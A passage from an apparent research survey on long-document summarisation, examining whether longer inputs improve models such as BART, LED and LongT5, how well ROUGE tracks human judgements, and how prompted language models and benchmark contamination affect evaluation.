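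A model may also receive the important sentences but fail to choose them. To test this, Koh and colleagues replaced the beginning of each document with sentences selected for their ROUGE-2 overlap with the reference, up to the same limit. They did this in both training and testing.

| ROUGE-1 of BART | 1K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, beginning of the paper | 43.84 | 45.72 | 46.60 |
| arXiv, selected sentences | 50.43 | 49.75 | 49.13 |
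| GovReport, beginning of the report | 56.55 | 57.45 | 58.35 |
| GovReport, selected sentences | 63.07 | 60.21 | 59.06 |

On arXiv, 1K of selected sentences scored 3.83 points higher than the first 8K of the paper. Adding more sentences to the selection lowered the score, presumably because the added sentences were less relevant and the model had to pick out the useful ones. At 8K, the two inputs should share most of their sentences for a paper of average length, but the selected sentences still scored 2.53 points higher. The selection may have stopped before reaching 8K or put the best sentences first, either of which would help the model.

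The oracle selection is strong evidence that choosing content matters more than adding it, but it overstates how much a real system could gain. It picks sentences by their overlap with the reference, and ROUGE scores the summary the same way, so the model's input already contains much of the abstract's wording. Real systems have to select without the reference. For one of them, DYLE, Koh and colleagues quote a ROUGE-1 of 46.41 on arXiv, slightly below BART with the first 8K tokens. On GovReport, DYLE's 61.01 is more than two points above either model with 8K, so learned selection can beat a longer input there.

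The Top-Down Transformer could be used in practice, and it provides evidence on selection. Pang and colleagues trained a second network to predict which source words will appear in the reference summary, and gave those words more weight when combining tokens into segments. The table compares this weighting with equal weights and with weights taken from the reference.

| ROUGE-1 | Equal weights | Predicted weights | Weights from the reference |
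|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 48.67 | 50.95 | 64.16 |
| PubMed | 48.34 | 51.05 | 55.15 |
| CNN/DM | 44.32 | 44.85 | 63.87 |

Predicted weights added 2.28 points on arXiv and 2.71 on PubMed without any more text. The arXiv gain is about what LED gained from a fourfold increase in input. The weights in the last column again reveal part of the reference summary, since they mark words that occur in it. But the column still shows that selection is hard even in short documents, because most CNN/DM articles fit easily into these models and knowing which words to use still raises the score by nearly 20 points.

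Finally, ROUGE may miss some of the improvement. It counts matching words, so it may not credit a finding from page ten that the model paraphrases. The score rose by 6.59 points when BART received 1K of selected sentences instead of the first 1K, but those sentences supplied matching words. Human raters found more of the reference's main ideas in BART's arXiv summaries as the input limit rose, though the increase was not significant for PEGASUS.

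Partial repetition and predictable style seem the best explanations for the high scores at 1K, because neither requires the model to use a long input. Poor selection better explains why the later text adds so little. None of these experiments separates the causes well enough to show how much each contributes.

### Evidence that the extra text does help

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that the gains are small but consistent. Longer inputs raised the scores of LED, LongT5, T5, BART and PEGASUS, which differ in pretraining, attention and tokeniser. Random variation in training would sometimes have lowered the scores instead.

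The gains from a longer input also appear on long documents, as expected. Zaheer and colleagues initialised BigBird from PEGASUS and evaluated both models on long and short documents. XSum, one of the short datasets, pairs BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries.

| Dataset | Median source length | PEGASUS | BigBird | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 6,151 | 43.85 | 46.63 | +2.78 |
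| BigPatent | 3,082 | 52.25 | 60.64 | +8.39 |
| PubMed | 2,715 | 44.53 | 46.32 | +1.79 |
| CNN/DM | 777 | 44.15 | 43.84 | −0.31 |
| XSum | 359 | 47.37 | 47.12 | −0.25 |

BigBird scored slightly lower than PEGASUS on both news datasets, where most articles already fit within PEGASUS's input limit, so better training alone probably doesn't explain its gains elsewhere. The biggest gain was on BigPatent, whose designers chose patents partly because important content is spread evenly through them. Patents are shorter than arXiv papers, so where the important content appears seems to matter more here than length alone.

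LongT5 shows a similar pattern. These are the test scores of its 3-billion-parameter version:

| ROUGE-1 | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 45.99 | 47.44 | 48.35 |
| PubMed | 48.99 | 50.04 | 50.23 |

When the input limit rose from 8K to 16K tokens, the score rose by 0.91 points on arXiv but only 0.19 on PubMed. The higher limit gives the model more text only for papers longer than 8K, which by T5's token count are slightly more than half of the arXiv papers and about one in eight PubMed papers. If the scores of all other papers stayed the same, these longer papers gained an average of about 1.7 points on arXiv and 1.6 on PubMed. The close match is partly luck, but we would expect similar gains if the extra text caused them.

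Models therefore benefit from the later parts of long papers, though not necessarily by combining distant passages. LED's decoder can attend to any position, so it could gain from a longer input just by finding additional useful sentences one at a time.

The best evidence that combining information helps is a comparison between the Top-Down Transformer and LED. Both start from BART and use the same local windows, and Koh and colleagues list the same 16K limit for both. With equal weights, the Top-Down Transformer scored 2.04 points higher than LED on arXiv. Pang and colleagues credit its segment level, which relates distant parts of the document. They may be right. The result contrasts with the ablation by Xiao and Carenini, in which whole-document context added nothing. But different groups trained the two models, and two nearly identical versions of BART from different groups differed by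 1.32 points at 4K. To settle the question, one group would have to train the Top-Down Transformer with and without its segment level.

### A protocol for testing input length

Researchers can use the following tests to check whether a model benefits from long inputs. The tests require no new data, and each addresses a different weakness of the experiments above.

1. **Vary the input limit.** Train the same pretrained model at 1K, 2K, 4K, 8K and 16K, with the same type of attention at every limit. Keep the number of updates, the maximum output length and the ROUGE settings fixed. Use at least three random seeds and report the spread.
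2. **Remove the middle or the end.** Divide each paper into thirds. Compare the summaries when the model receives the whole paper, the paper without its middle third, the paper without its last third, and the first third alone.
3. **Shuffle the sections.** Change the order of the sections but keep the sentences within each in order.
4. **Report scores by document length.** Group the test papers by token count, for example up to 4K, 4K to 8K, 8K to 16K and over 16K, and give the difference between input limits for each group.

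The first test should include a run that separates the effect of length from other changes to the model. Beltagy and colleagues did this for WikiHop, a question-answering dataset whose evidence is spread over several documents. Longformer started from RoBERTa but had more pretraining, so they also ran it with RoBERTa's 512-token limit and full self-attention. Its accuracy was then 71.7%, slightly below RoBERTa's 72.4%, but it rose to 73.1% at 2,048 tokens and 73.8% at 4,096. The extra pretraining alone therefore didn't explain Longformer's gain over RoBERTa.

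Removing parts of the paper can reveal repetition. Suppose a model scores 47 with the full paper, 46.5 without the middle, 46.5 without the end, and 43 with the first third alone. Removing either part lowers the score by half a point, but removing both lowers it by four. The two parts probably contain much of the same information, and the model can use either one. If the model scored 46 with the first third alone, the losses would add up, and neither part would contribute much that the other could replace.

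In both the removal and the shuffling tests, a model trained on whole papers may do badly on edited ones just because they differ from its training data. The safest approach is to train a separate model on papers edited in the same way. Editing only the test papers takes much less compute and shows what an existing model relies on, but a drop in the score can then mean either that the model needed the missing text or that the edited papers were too unlike its training data.

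Shuffling the document tests whether the model uses its order. If the score hardly changes, the model may be collecting useful sentences without following the argument from one section to the next. A drop is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to take conclusions from the end. That would help it summarise papers, but it depends more on position than on connecting distant passages.

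Grouping papers by length provides a control. When the limit rises from 4K to 8K, the model's input doesn't change for papers of up to 4K tokens, so their scores should stay about the same. If they rise by a point, something about the training has changed, and that change may also explain some of the gain on longer papers. Each group should contain the same papers at every limit, because long and short papers may differ in subject, style and the quality of their abstracts.

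Many research groups could run the full set of tests. Koh and colleagues needed three to four days to train each 8K model on one graphics card with 24 GiB of memory. Three runs at each of the four limits up to 8K would take at most 48 days on one such card, or 12 days on four. The 16K runs would take longer and might need more memory. A researcher without enough compute for the full set can drop the intermediate limits first, since two limits with three seeds each are more informative than five limits with one.

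## Whether higher ROUGE means better summaries

On scientific papers, a longer input usually adds two or three points to ROUGE-1. To check whether higher scores mean better summaries, researchers compare ROUGE scores with human judgements of the same summaries. The two mostly agree when systems differ a lot in quality. For news systems as close as those in most papers, ROUGE is little better than chance at identifying the better one. On long documents, summaries with higher scores tend to contain more of the important content, but not fewer factual errors.

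### How people judge summaries

One method is a rating scale. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had raters score CNN/DM summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- coherence: whether the sentences build on one another
- consistency: whether the article supports everything in the summary
- fluency: whether each sentence is well written
- relevance: whether the summary contains the important content and little else

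Raters often disagree, so a study should report how closely their scores match. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The three experts in *SummEval* reached only 0.41 at first. Alpha rose to 0.71 after they rechecked scores that were far from their colleagues', which they could see. The crowd workers, five per summary, reached 0.49, but their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. For example, one accurate summary contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, marking it down for consistency when the problem was fluency.

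A second method replaces the scale with yes-or-no questions. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) split each reference summary into short facts and asked crowd workers whether a system's summary contained each one. The reference for one football report has 13 facts, including "Bayern Munich beat Porto" and "Thomas Muller led the celebrations using a megaphone". BART's summary contained seven of the 13, so it scored 0.54.

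Workers answer such questions more consistently. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) reported an alpha of 0.76 with a similar method, compared with 0.27 when workers rated the similarity between summary and reference from 1 to 5. But all the facts come from the reference, so a summary gets no credit for including something important that the reference omits.

### Single summaries and whole systems

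*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) defines two levels at which researchers can compare a metric with human scores. For the summary-level correlation, they correlate the metric's scores with the human scores across different systems' summaries of each document, then average the correlations over all documents. For the system-level correlation, they average each system's metric scores and human scores over all documents, then correlate the averages.

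Many studies measure the correlation with Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs that the metric and the raters order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 0.4 means that they order 70% of the pairs the same way.

The two levels can give opposite results. Suppose three systems, A, B and C, each summarise three documents:

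| | Rating of A | B | C | ROUGE-1 of A | B | C | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 38 | 40 | 42 | −1 |
| Document 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 50 | 44 | 38 | −1 |
| Document 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 44 | 42 | 40 | 1 |
| Average of the scores | 4 | 3 | 2 | 44 | 42 | 40 | 1 |

On the first two documents, ROUGE-1 puts the summaries in exactly the wrong order. The summary-level correlation is therefore (−1 − 1 + 1)/3 = −0.33. But the averages are in the right order, so the system-level correlation is 1.

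With only three documents, a metric that is weak on single summaries could rank systems correctly by coincidence. Over hundreds of documents, a metric that is only slightly better than chance on single summaries can rank systems reliably, because its errors cancel out as long as they don't favour one system. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) introduces QAEval, which generates questions from the reference and checks how many the summary answers. QAEval had the highest system-level correlations with human judgements of the metrics tested, but its summary-level correlations were unremarkable.

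A metric can also agree with human judgements of individual summaries but not of whole systems. In Bhandari and colleagues' tests of extractive news systems, MoverScore, which compares the meanings of words, had a summary-level correlation of 0.74 but a system-level correlation of 0.05.

Showing that one model beats another requires a metric that is reliable at the system level, while deciding which of two summaries of a report to trust requires one that is reliable for individual summaries.

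### News

*SummEval* covers 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. At the system level, ROUGE-1 had a Kendall's tau of 0.41 with experts' relevance ratings, so it put about seven in ten pairs of systems in the same order as the experts did. This test favoured ROUGE because Fabbri and colleagues scored each summary against 11 references instead of the usual one.

ROUGE's correlation with factual consistency was higher, at 0.53, which is surprising because the metric doesn't use the article. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this happened because most of the systems copied heavily. Copied text is nearly always accurate, and it often matches the reference too. Density, which measures copying and doesn't use the reference, had an even higher correlation with consistency (0.65). ROUGE's correlation with consistency should therefore weaken for systems that write more of their own sentences.

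The experts also rated the references, and scored them lower than the article's first three sentences on every quality. For relevance, the references averaged 3.77, the first three sentences 4.14 and BART's summaries 4.25. Some references contained advertising, such as "click here for the latest manchester united news". When a system's summaries are already better than the references, making them more similar to the references may not improve them.

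Bhandari and colleagues tested 25 systems on 100 CNN/DM articles. Of the eight metrics they compared, ROUGE-2 correlated best with human judgments, both for abstractive systems and for the full set. Other metrics had done better on data from 2008 and 2009, so the best metric on one dataset may not be the best on another. When they kept only the top systems from the full set, every metric's correlation fell.

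This matters because new systems usually compete with the best existing ones. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/DM was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. They then recalculated the correlations for pairs of systems no further apart than that:

| Tau between ROUGE-1 and people | All pairs | Pairs less than 0.5 points apart |
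|---|---|---|
| *SummEval* data | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Bhandari and colleagues' data | 0.73 | 0.0 |

When two systems' ROUGE-1 scores differed by only a typical published improvement, ROUGE-1 was little or no better than chance at predicting which system people preferred. Most of its good overall correlation came from pairs that were 5 or 10 points apart. The estimate is rough because only about 24 pairs in the *SummEval* data had scores this close, and the human rankings may also be unreliable for such similar systems. Deutsch and colleagues still expect steady gains in ROUGE over several years to reflect better systems, even if many of the individual steps don't.

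Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with more documents. They had workers check summaries of 500 CNN/DM articles written by 12 recent systems, then sorted the 66 pairs of systems by the gap between their human scores. ROUGE-1 ranked 6 of the 11 closest pairs correctly, 9 of the next 11 and all of the other 44.

They also calculated how often a human evaluation would detect a real difference. For two systems 1 to 2 points apart on ROUGE-1 recall, an evaluation with 100 articles finds a significant difference only about 20% of the time, and one with 500 articles about half the time. Most papers use 50 to 100 articles in their human evaluations. If an evaluation of that size finds no difference, that is only weak evidence that a small ROUGE gain doesn't reflect a better system, though the gain is also weak evidence that it does.

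Longer inputs raise scores on arXiv by two or three points. These gains are larger than the differences ROUGE-1 can't rank on news, but smaller than those it ranks easily. The thresholds may not apply to scientific papers, whose reference summaries are about four times as long as those for news.

### Chats

Gliwa and colleagues used human ratings to question ROUGE when they introduced SAMSum. Two linguists marked summaries of news articles and chats as poor (−1), partly right (0) or good (1).

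| | Summaries | ROUGE-1 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Fast Abs RL | 50 | 42.33 | 0.33 |
| News, DynamicConv | 50 | 37.19 | 0.03 |
| **News, all** | 100 | 39.76 | 0.18 |
| Chats, DynamicConv with GPT-2 embeddings | 50 | 48.63 | −0.33 |
| Chats, Fast Abs RL | 50 | 42.16 | −0.55 |
| Chats, Fast Abs RL Enhanced | 50 | 39.79 | −0.63 |
| **Chats, all** | 150 | 43.53 | −0.50 |

The chat summaries scored almost four points higher on ROUGE-1 than the news summaries, but the linguists thought they were much worse. The paper's text says there were 150 news and 100 chat summaries, while its table has those numbers the other way round. The table is almost certainly right, because it lists two news systems and three chat systems with 50 summaries each. The p-values also fit the table. For the chats, Gliwa and colleagues report a correlation of 0.32 between ROUGE-1 and the ratings, with a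 p-value of 0.000077. That is about what a sample of 150 would give, while a sample of 100 would give about 0.001.

One of their examples shows how a bad chat summary can score well. Randolph asks Maya, who is at the pharmacy, to buy him earplugs. The reference summary is "maya will buy 5 packs of earplugs for randolph at the pharmacy". One system's summary was "randolph will buy some earplugs for maya", which reverses the roles. It still scores 63 on ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, even though who does what is often the whole content of a short chat.

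Gliwa and colleagues conclude that ROUGE corresponds to quality much better for news than for chats. The evidence from the ratings is weaker than it seems, because the difference between the correlations (0.47 for news and 0.32 for chats) could easily be due to chance with samples of this size (p is about 0.17). Within each dataset, ROUGE-1 also ranked the systems in the same order as the linguists. It failed only when comparing the two datasets, where the references differ in length and style, so the scores aren't on a common scale.

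Later evidence also suggests that ROUGE can rank systems that summarise chats. Liu and colleagues tested eight systems on 500 SAMSum chats, using facts from the reference summaries as the standard. ROUGE-1 had a system-level tau of 0.93, so it ranked 27 of the 28 pairs of systems correctly. The summary-level tau was only 0.44. Researchers can therefore use ROUGE to compare systems on SAMSum, but a high score for a single summary does not guarantee that it correctly reports who does what.

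### Long documents

Koh and colleagues ran a human evaluation of the BART and PEGASUS models they had trained on arXiv and GovReport. Each dataset had 12 models, six that received the beginning of the document and six that received sentences selected for their overlap with the reference summary. Three annotators judged 408 summaries, 204 per dataset, containing 4,190 sentences in total. All 12 models summarised the same documents, so the summaries cover only 17 documents per dataset. One annotator had worked in accounting and finance, and the other two were doctoral students in public health and computer science, so they were probably not specialists in the subjects of most of the arXiv papers.

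The annotators judged two qualities:

- Relevance: the percentage of the reference's main ideas that the summary contains.
- Factual consistency: the percentage of the summary's sentences without a factual error. Errors include wrong names, wrong times or places, claims that aren't in the source, and sentences that connect facts incorrectly.

The annotators' agreement was moderate, with an alpha of 0.59 for relevance. For factual consistency, an average of 84% of annotators agreed with the majority on each sentence.

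Koh and colleagues then correlated these scores with several metrics, including METEOR and BERTScore. Like ROUGE, METEOR counts matching words, but it also treats synonyms as matches. BERTScore compares the words' vector representations.

| Pearson correlation | Relevance, arXiv | Relevance, GovReport | Factual consistency, arXiv | Factual consistency, GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
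| ROUGE-2 | 0.14 | 0.43 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.38 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| METEOR | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-1 had the highest correlation with relevance of all the metrics tested, though on arXiv its lead over METEOR is too small to mean much. Its correlation of 0.29 on arXiv is also weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation in relevance, compared with 28% on GovReport. None of the correlations with factual consistency in the table is statistically significant.

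These correlations are for single summaries. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) used the same ratings to compare whole systems, and ROUGE-1 did much better, with rank correlations of 0.88 on arXiv and 0.92 on GovReport. But the comparison was easy, because six of the twelve systems received sentences selected with the help of the reference, which raised their ROUGE scores by several points and generally their relevance too. If people ranked all six of these systems above the other six, a metric that separated the two groups but ordered the systems within each at random would have an average correlation of 0.76.

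#### Whether longer inputs helped readers

For the models that read the beginning of the document, Koh and colleagues estimated how much the human scores rose with each additional 1K tokens of input. The table compares these estimates with the rise in ROUGE-1 between the 1K and 8K limits. Asterisks mark statistically significant increases.

| | ROUGE-1, 1K to 8K | Relevance per 1K tokens | Factual consistency per 1K tokens |
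|---|---|---|---|
| BART, arXiv | +2.76 | +2.78* | +1.98* |
| PEGASUS, arXiv | +2.70 | +0.31 | +0.81 |
| BART, GovReport | +1.80 | +3.03* | +1.03 |
| PEGASUS, GovReport | +1.40 | +1.95* | +0.67 |

Relevance rose significantly in three of the four cases. On arXiv, BART's relevance increased by 2.78 percentage points per 1K tokens, or about 19 points between 1K and 8K. This substantial improvement makes the ROUGE gain of under three points look less trivial. It is also evidence that the gain isn't just stylistic, since the annotators looked for ideas rather than matching words.

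The PEGASUS result on arXiv suggests that a gain in ROUGE can't be reliably converted into a gain in quality. PEGASUS's ROUGE-1 rose by about as much as BART's, but its relevance rose by only about 2 points over the same range, which could be due to chance. Each of these estimates is based on about 51 summaries, so PEGASUS may have improved by more than the data show. Even so, readers who see a gain of 2.7 ROUGE-1 points in a paper can't tell whether relevance improved as much as BART's did or as little as PEGASUS's.

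When the models received selected sentences, a higher limit did not significantly change relevance. Koh and colleagues take this as a sign that both models can reason through long texts, because the extra material made the task harder without lowering relevance. That conclusion seems too strong, because the annotators didn't record whether a summary connected distant parts of the document.

#### Factual errors

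On average, 35% of the arXiv summaries and 81% of the GovReport summaries contained at least one factual error. PEGASUS had the lowest rate on both datasets, with 21% on arXiv when given the first 8K tokens and 60% on GovReport when given 1K tokens of selected sentences.

Length explains part of the difference between the datasets, because a longer summary has more room for error. If the arXiv summaries had 6 sentences each and the GovReport ones 15, and errors occurred independently, these rates would correspond to errors in about 7% of arXiv sentences and 10% of GovReport sentences. Koh and colleagues also point out that the arXiv papers had gone through more cleaning, which made some errors, such as wrong names, less likely.

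Selecting sentences by ROUGE often made the summaries more relevant but less accurate. The selected sentences come from different parts of the document, so the text is disjointed, and the models more often connected facts incorrectly. These mistakes matter especially for long-context modelling because they occur when a model combines information, but they barely affect ROUGE scores.

The annotators also rated PEGASUS's summaries as considerably better and more accurate than BART's, although PEGASUS had only a small lead on ROUGE.

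### Whether the human scores are independent of ROUGE

Koh and colleagues find their results reassuring for researchers who use ROUGE to measure relevance. They suggest that ROUGE works on these datasets because scientific papers and government reports use formal language. A summary of a paper on neutron stars will almost certainly use the term "neutron star", so word overlap is a better guide to content in these documents than in chats. They warn that this may not hold for summaries that paraphrase more.

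The annotators scored relevance against the reference, as ROUGE does, so some agreement between them is to be expected even if the reference is a poor summary. For example, a summary earned no credit from either for mentioning a study's limitations, which arXiv abstracts usually omit. Koh and colleagues chose the reference as the standard because a paper's author is arguably the best person to summarise it. That is a fair argument when the abstract is intact, but more than 15% of the references in the arXiv test set are unreadable.

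Whether ROUGE agrees with human ratings can depend on what the raters compare the summary with. Liu and colleagues had workers rate the summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles in several ways. ROUGE-1 had a system-level tau of 0.84 with the workers' ratings when they compared a summary with the reference, but −0.21 when they compared it with the article. The two sets of human ratings were slightly negatively correlated (−0.25), although both should measure whether a summary has the important content.

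This doesn't prove that ROUGE fails to measure relevance, because the workers who rated summaries against the article may have preferred longer ones. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with summary length and 0.93 with ratings from workers who hadn't seen the article. ROUGE's F1 score doesn't reward length in the same way. One system in the study wrote summaries 40% longer than another's and scored only 0.3 points higher on ROUGE-1.

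The *SummEval* ratings are better evidence here. The experts judged relevance to the article, and ROUGE-1 still correlated with their ratings (tau = 0.41). They could also see the reference, but they gave it low marks, so they weren't just rewarding similarity to it. The systems in *SummEval* also varied more in quality than those Liu and colleagues tested, which makes them easier to rank. ROUGE-1 therefore seems to measure some relevance to the article, not only similarity to the reference, at least on news and for systems that aren't too close in quality.

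The human study can't show whether higher ROUGE means better summaries for arXiv and GovReport, because it has no ratings of relevance against the source. In a more independent test, specialists would read each paper, list its main ideas without looking at the abstract, and check which of them a summary contains. If they also noted where in the paper each idea appears, their ratings would show whether a longer input helps a model include more ideas from the later pages.

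The objection matters less for the effect of input length. The annotators found that BART's summaries contained more of the abstract's ideas when the model read more of the paper, which is a real change in content whether or not the abstract is a good reference. Factual errors are a more serious problem for ROUGE, because the annotators checked for them against the source rather than the abstract, and higher ROUGE scores did not indicate fewer errors.

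### What happens when the references are bad

Gigant and colleagues tested how much ROUGE depends on good references by replacing more and more of them, each with three random sentences from its source. They repeated the experiment with the first three and the last three sentences. As the references got worse, the system-level correlation between ROUGE-1 and human relevance ratings became less reliable.

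They also combined ROUGE-1 with their own reference-free metric, which checks whether a summary contains the source's most distinctive phrases. The combination held up better when the references were damaged. With the original references, it raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.80 on the *SummEval* data and from 0.88 to 0.90 on arXiv, but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.85 on GovReport. With only 12 systems on arXiv and GovReport, the smaller differences mean little.

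The experiment probably doesn't reproduce the faults in the real arXiv references. Many of the faulty references are genuine abstracts with missing text, so they still contain some of the right content, while three random sentences may contain none. The correlation of 0.88 on arXiv isn't evidence that such faults are harmless, because annotators judged relevance against the same references. If an abstract had lost its main finding, including that finding would not have raised a summary's ROUGE or relevance score.

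Even a reference without errors can be a poor standard if it copies a lot from the source. Gigant and colleagues cite a machine translation study in which paraphrasing the reference translations sharply lowered scores on BLEU, a word-overlap metric similar to ROUGE, but raised their correlation with human judgement. Many matches with the original references had come from phrases that followed the structure of the source sentence, while matches with the paraphrases had more to do with meaning. Gigant and colleagues expect the same for summaries, where copied phrases could have a similar effect, but they didn't test it. If they are right, paraphrasing the references would lower every system's ROUGE score and make the ranking more trustworthy.

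## Testing current language models on summarisation datasets

Researchers fine-tuned most of the models discussed so far, meaning they trained them further on sources and references from the same dataset they later tested them on. With a current language model, they usually just supply the source and ask for a summary of, say, three sentences. A model prompted this way hasn't learned the usual length and wording of the dataset's references, so it can score much lower on ROUGE than a fine-tuned model even if readers prefer its summaries.

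### Low ROUGE scores for summaries that readers prefer

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions with BRIO, which was fine-tuned on CNN/DM, and T0, a prompted model trained on many tasks, including CNN/DM. For each of 100 new CNN articles, three readers saw all three summaries and picked the best and the worst by their own standards. Goyal and colleagues calculated ROUGE on a different sample, 500 CNN articles from the old test set.

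| | Best summary | Worst summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 38.49 | 31.44 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 35.06 | 28.46 |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 31.86 | 24.71 |

Readers most often chose GPT-3's summaries, although GPT-3 had the lowest ROUGE scores. Among fine-tuned news systems, a lead of more than five points usually means better summaries, but BRIO led GPT-3 by 6.7 ROUGE-L points without producing better ones. The gap was even larger on the Daily Mail (11.1 points) and XSum (20.4).

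The preference for GPT-3 was clear, but its summary was the unanimous choice of all three readers for fewer than 30% of the articles. Its summaries were also longer (about 68 words, compared with 58 for BRIO), and people often prefer longer summaries.

T0's scores show how much training on a dataset helps. T0 beat GPT-3 on ROUGE-1 by 3.2 points on CNN, 4.3 on the Daily Mail and 15.4 on XSum, all of which it was trained on. It scored 1.8 points lower than GPT-3 on Newsroom, which it wasn't trained on. This is probably because T0 had learned to imitate the reference summaries of the other three datasets, not because it was a worse summariser on Newsroom.

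Imitating reference summaries helps readers only if the references are good. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate summaries of CNN/DM and XSum articles. On CNN/DM, the references averaged 3.94 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.38 for a fine-tuned PEGASUS and 4.60 for an instruction-trained GPT-3. Putting five XSum references in the prompt as examples lowered the share of GPT-3's summaries that were faithful to the article from 97% to 77%. Adding five examples hardly changed its ratings on CNN/DM, whose references are more accurate.

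ROUGE was still useful for comparing prompted models with each other. On CNN/DM, a prompted model that led another by more than 5 ROUGE-L points usually had better human ratings too. Such a comparison is fair only if the summaries are of similar length, which a word limit in the prompt doesn't guarantee. GPT-3 regularly exceeded its limit, so Zhang and colleagues had to ask for 25 words to get about 50. A paper that reports ROUGE for a prompted model should therefore give the exact prompt and the average output length.

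### Human references and the models of 2026

Zhang and colleagues also paid six freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles, and readers liked the writers' and GPT-3's summaries equally often. Results like this led some researchers to conclude that language models had more or less solved summarisation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested that conclusion on much stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5.

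They used five datasets, none of which is among the five standard ones:

- CNNSum: Chinese web novels, with synopses by editors (unrelated to CNN/DM)
- SciNews: scientific papers, with news articles about them for the general public
- DiverseSumm: sets of news articles about the same event
- VISTA: recorded talks about scientific papers, with the papers' abstracts
- EurLexSum: European Union laws in 24 languages, with official summaries

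For each of 1,820 sources, three annotators saw the human reference and the five models' summaries in random order, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and then ranked all six. All the annotators had passed a test that only 167 of 787 applicants passed.

The annotators ranked the human reference above the model's summary 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. The references scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. These differences are fairly small on a five-point scale, but they were consistent enough to decide most rankings. In a smaller test with 120 sources, Liu and colleagues tried changing the prompt, having the models list the main claims first, and having them correct their own drafts. In each case,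 the references still scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness.

The models might have seen the published references in training, which would make them look better than they are. As a check, 81 crowd workers wrote 120 new summaries, following the same instructions as the models and using no AI tools. These summaries beat the models' on informativeness and faithfulness by 0.03 to 0.09 points more than the original references did on the same sources. With only 24 summaries per dataset, this increase could be due to chance, but the test shows that the human lead doesn't depend on the original references.

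Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured the models because they asked for one overall preference, and a fluent style can hide missing content. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also collected separate ratings, which showed the opposite of the 2026 pattern. GPT-3 was slightly ahead of the freelancers on faithfulness (0.98 to 0.93) and relevance (4.40 to 4.26), while the freelancers led on coherence.

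Source length may explain more. Zhang and colleagues used short news articles, whereas most of the 2026 sources were much longer. Liu and colleagues split the SciNews papers into three equal groups by length and had the language models grade the summaries. The table gives the human lead over the average model.

| SciNews papers | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | +0.18 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
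| Middle third | +0.29 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| Longest third | +0.54 | +0.57 | +0.13 |

If the models' summaries get worse relative to human ones as papers get longer, the models may be struggling to use long sources. SciNews isn't the best dataset for showing this because its references are news articles, whose writers add background that isn't in the paper. Some of the references' informativeness therefore doesn't come from reading the paper well. When Liu and colleagues used automatic tools to check each claim against the source alone, the SciNews references scored 0.69 and the models averaged 0.74. On the other four datasets, the references were ahead by about 0.06. The human raters scored the SciNews references higher on faithfulness, but they may have accepted background that was true but not in the paper.

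The study is a reason to take reference summaries more seriously on datasets where people wrote them carefully. It provides less evidence about PubMed and arXiv, whose references are authors' abstracts, and none about newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Models that may have seen the abstract

The papers and abstracts in the PubMed and arXiv datasets have been public since 2018 or earlier. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which probably include many of them. A model that has memorised an abstract can get a high ROUGE score without using the paper. This problem, known as contamination, is why Goyal and colleagues showed their readers new articles.

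Some models have also been trained on the summarisation task. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, point out that Flan, a popular collection of training tasks, includes CNN/DM and SAMSum. A model trained on Flan has learned the style of their reference summaries, so testing it with a prompt is much like testing a fine-tuned model.

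One way to avoid contamination is to test a model on papers newer than the model. *AcademicEval* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) splits arXiv papers by date, and its first test set contains only papers from June and July 2024. In one of its four tasks, a model receives the title and the paper without its conclusion, about 9,000 tokens on average, and writes the abstract. Zhang and colleagues plan to add new papers regularly, because a test set from 2024 no longer protects against contamination in a model trained in 2026. But scores from different rounds are for different papers, so older models must be rerun for a fair comparison.

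They also tried giving the models only the title:

| ROUGE-L | Title and paper | Title only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 70B | 25.0 | 18.8 | 75% |
| Hermes (8x7B) | 26.1 | 19.3 | 74% |

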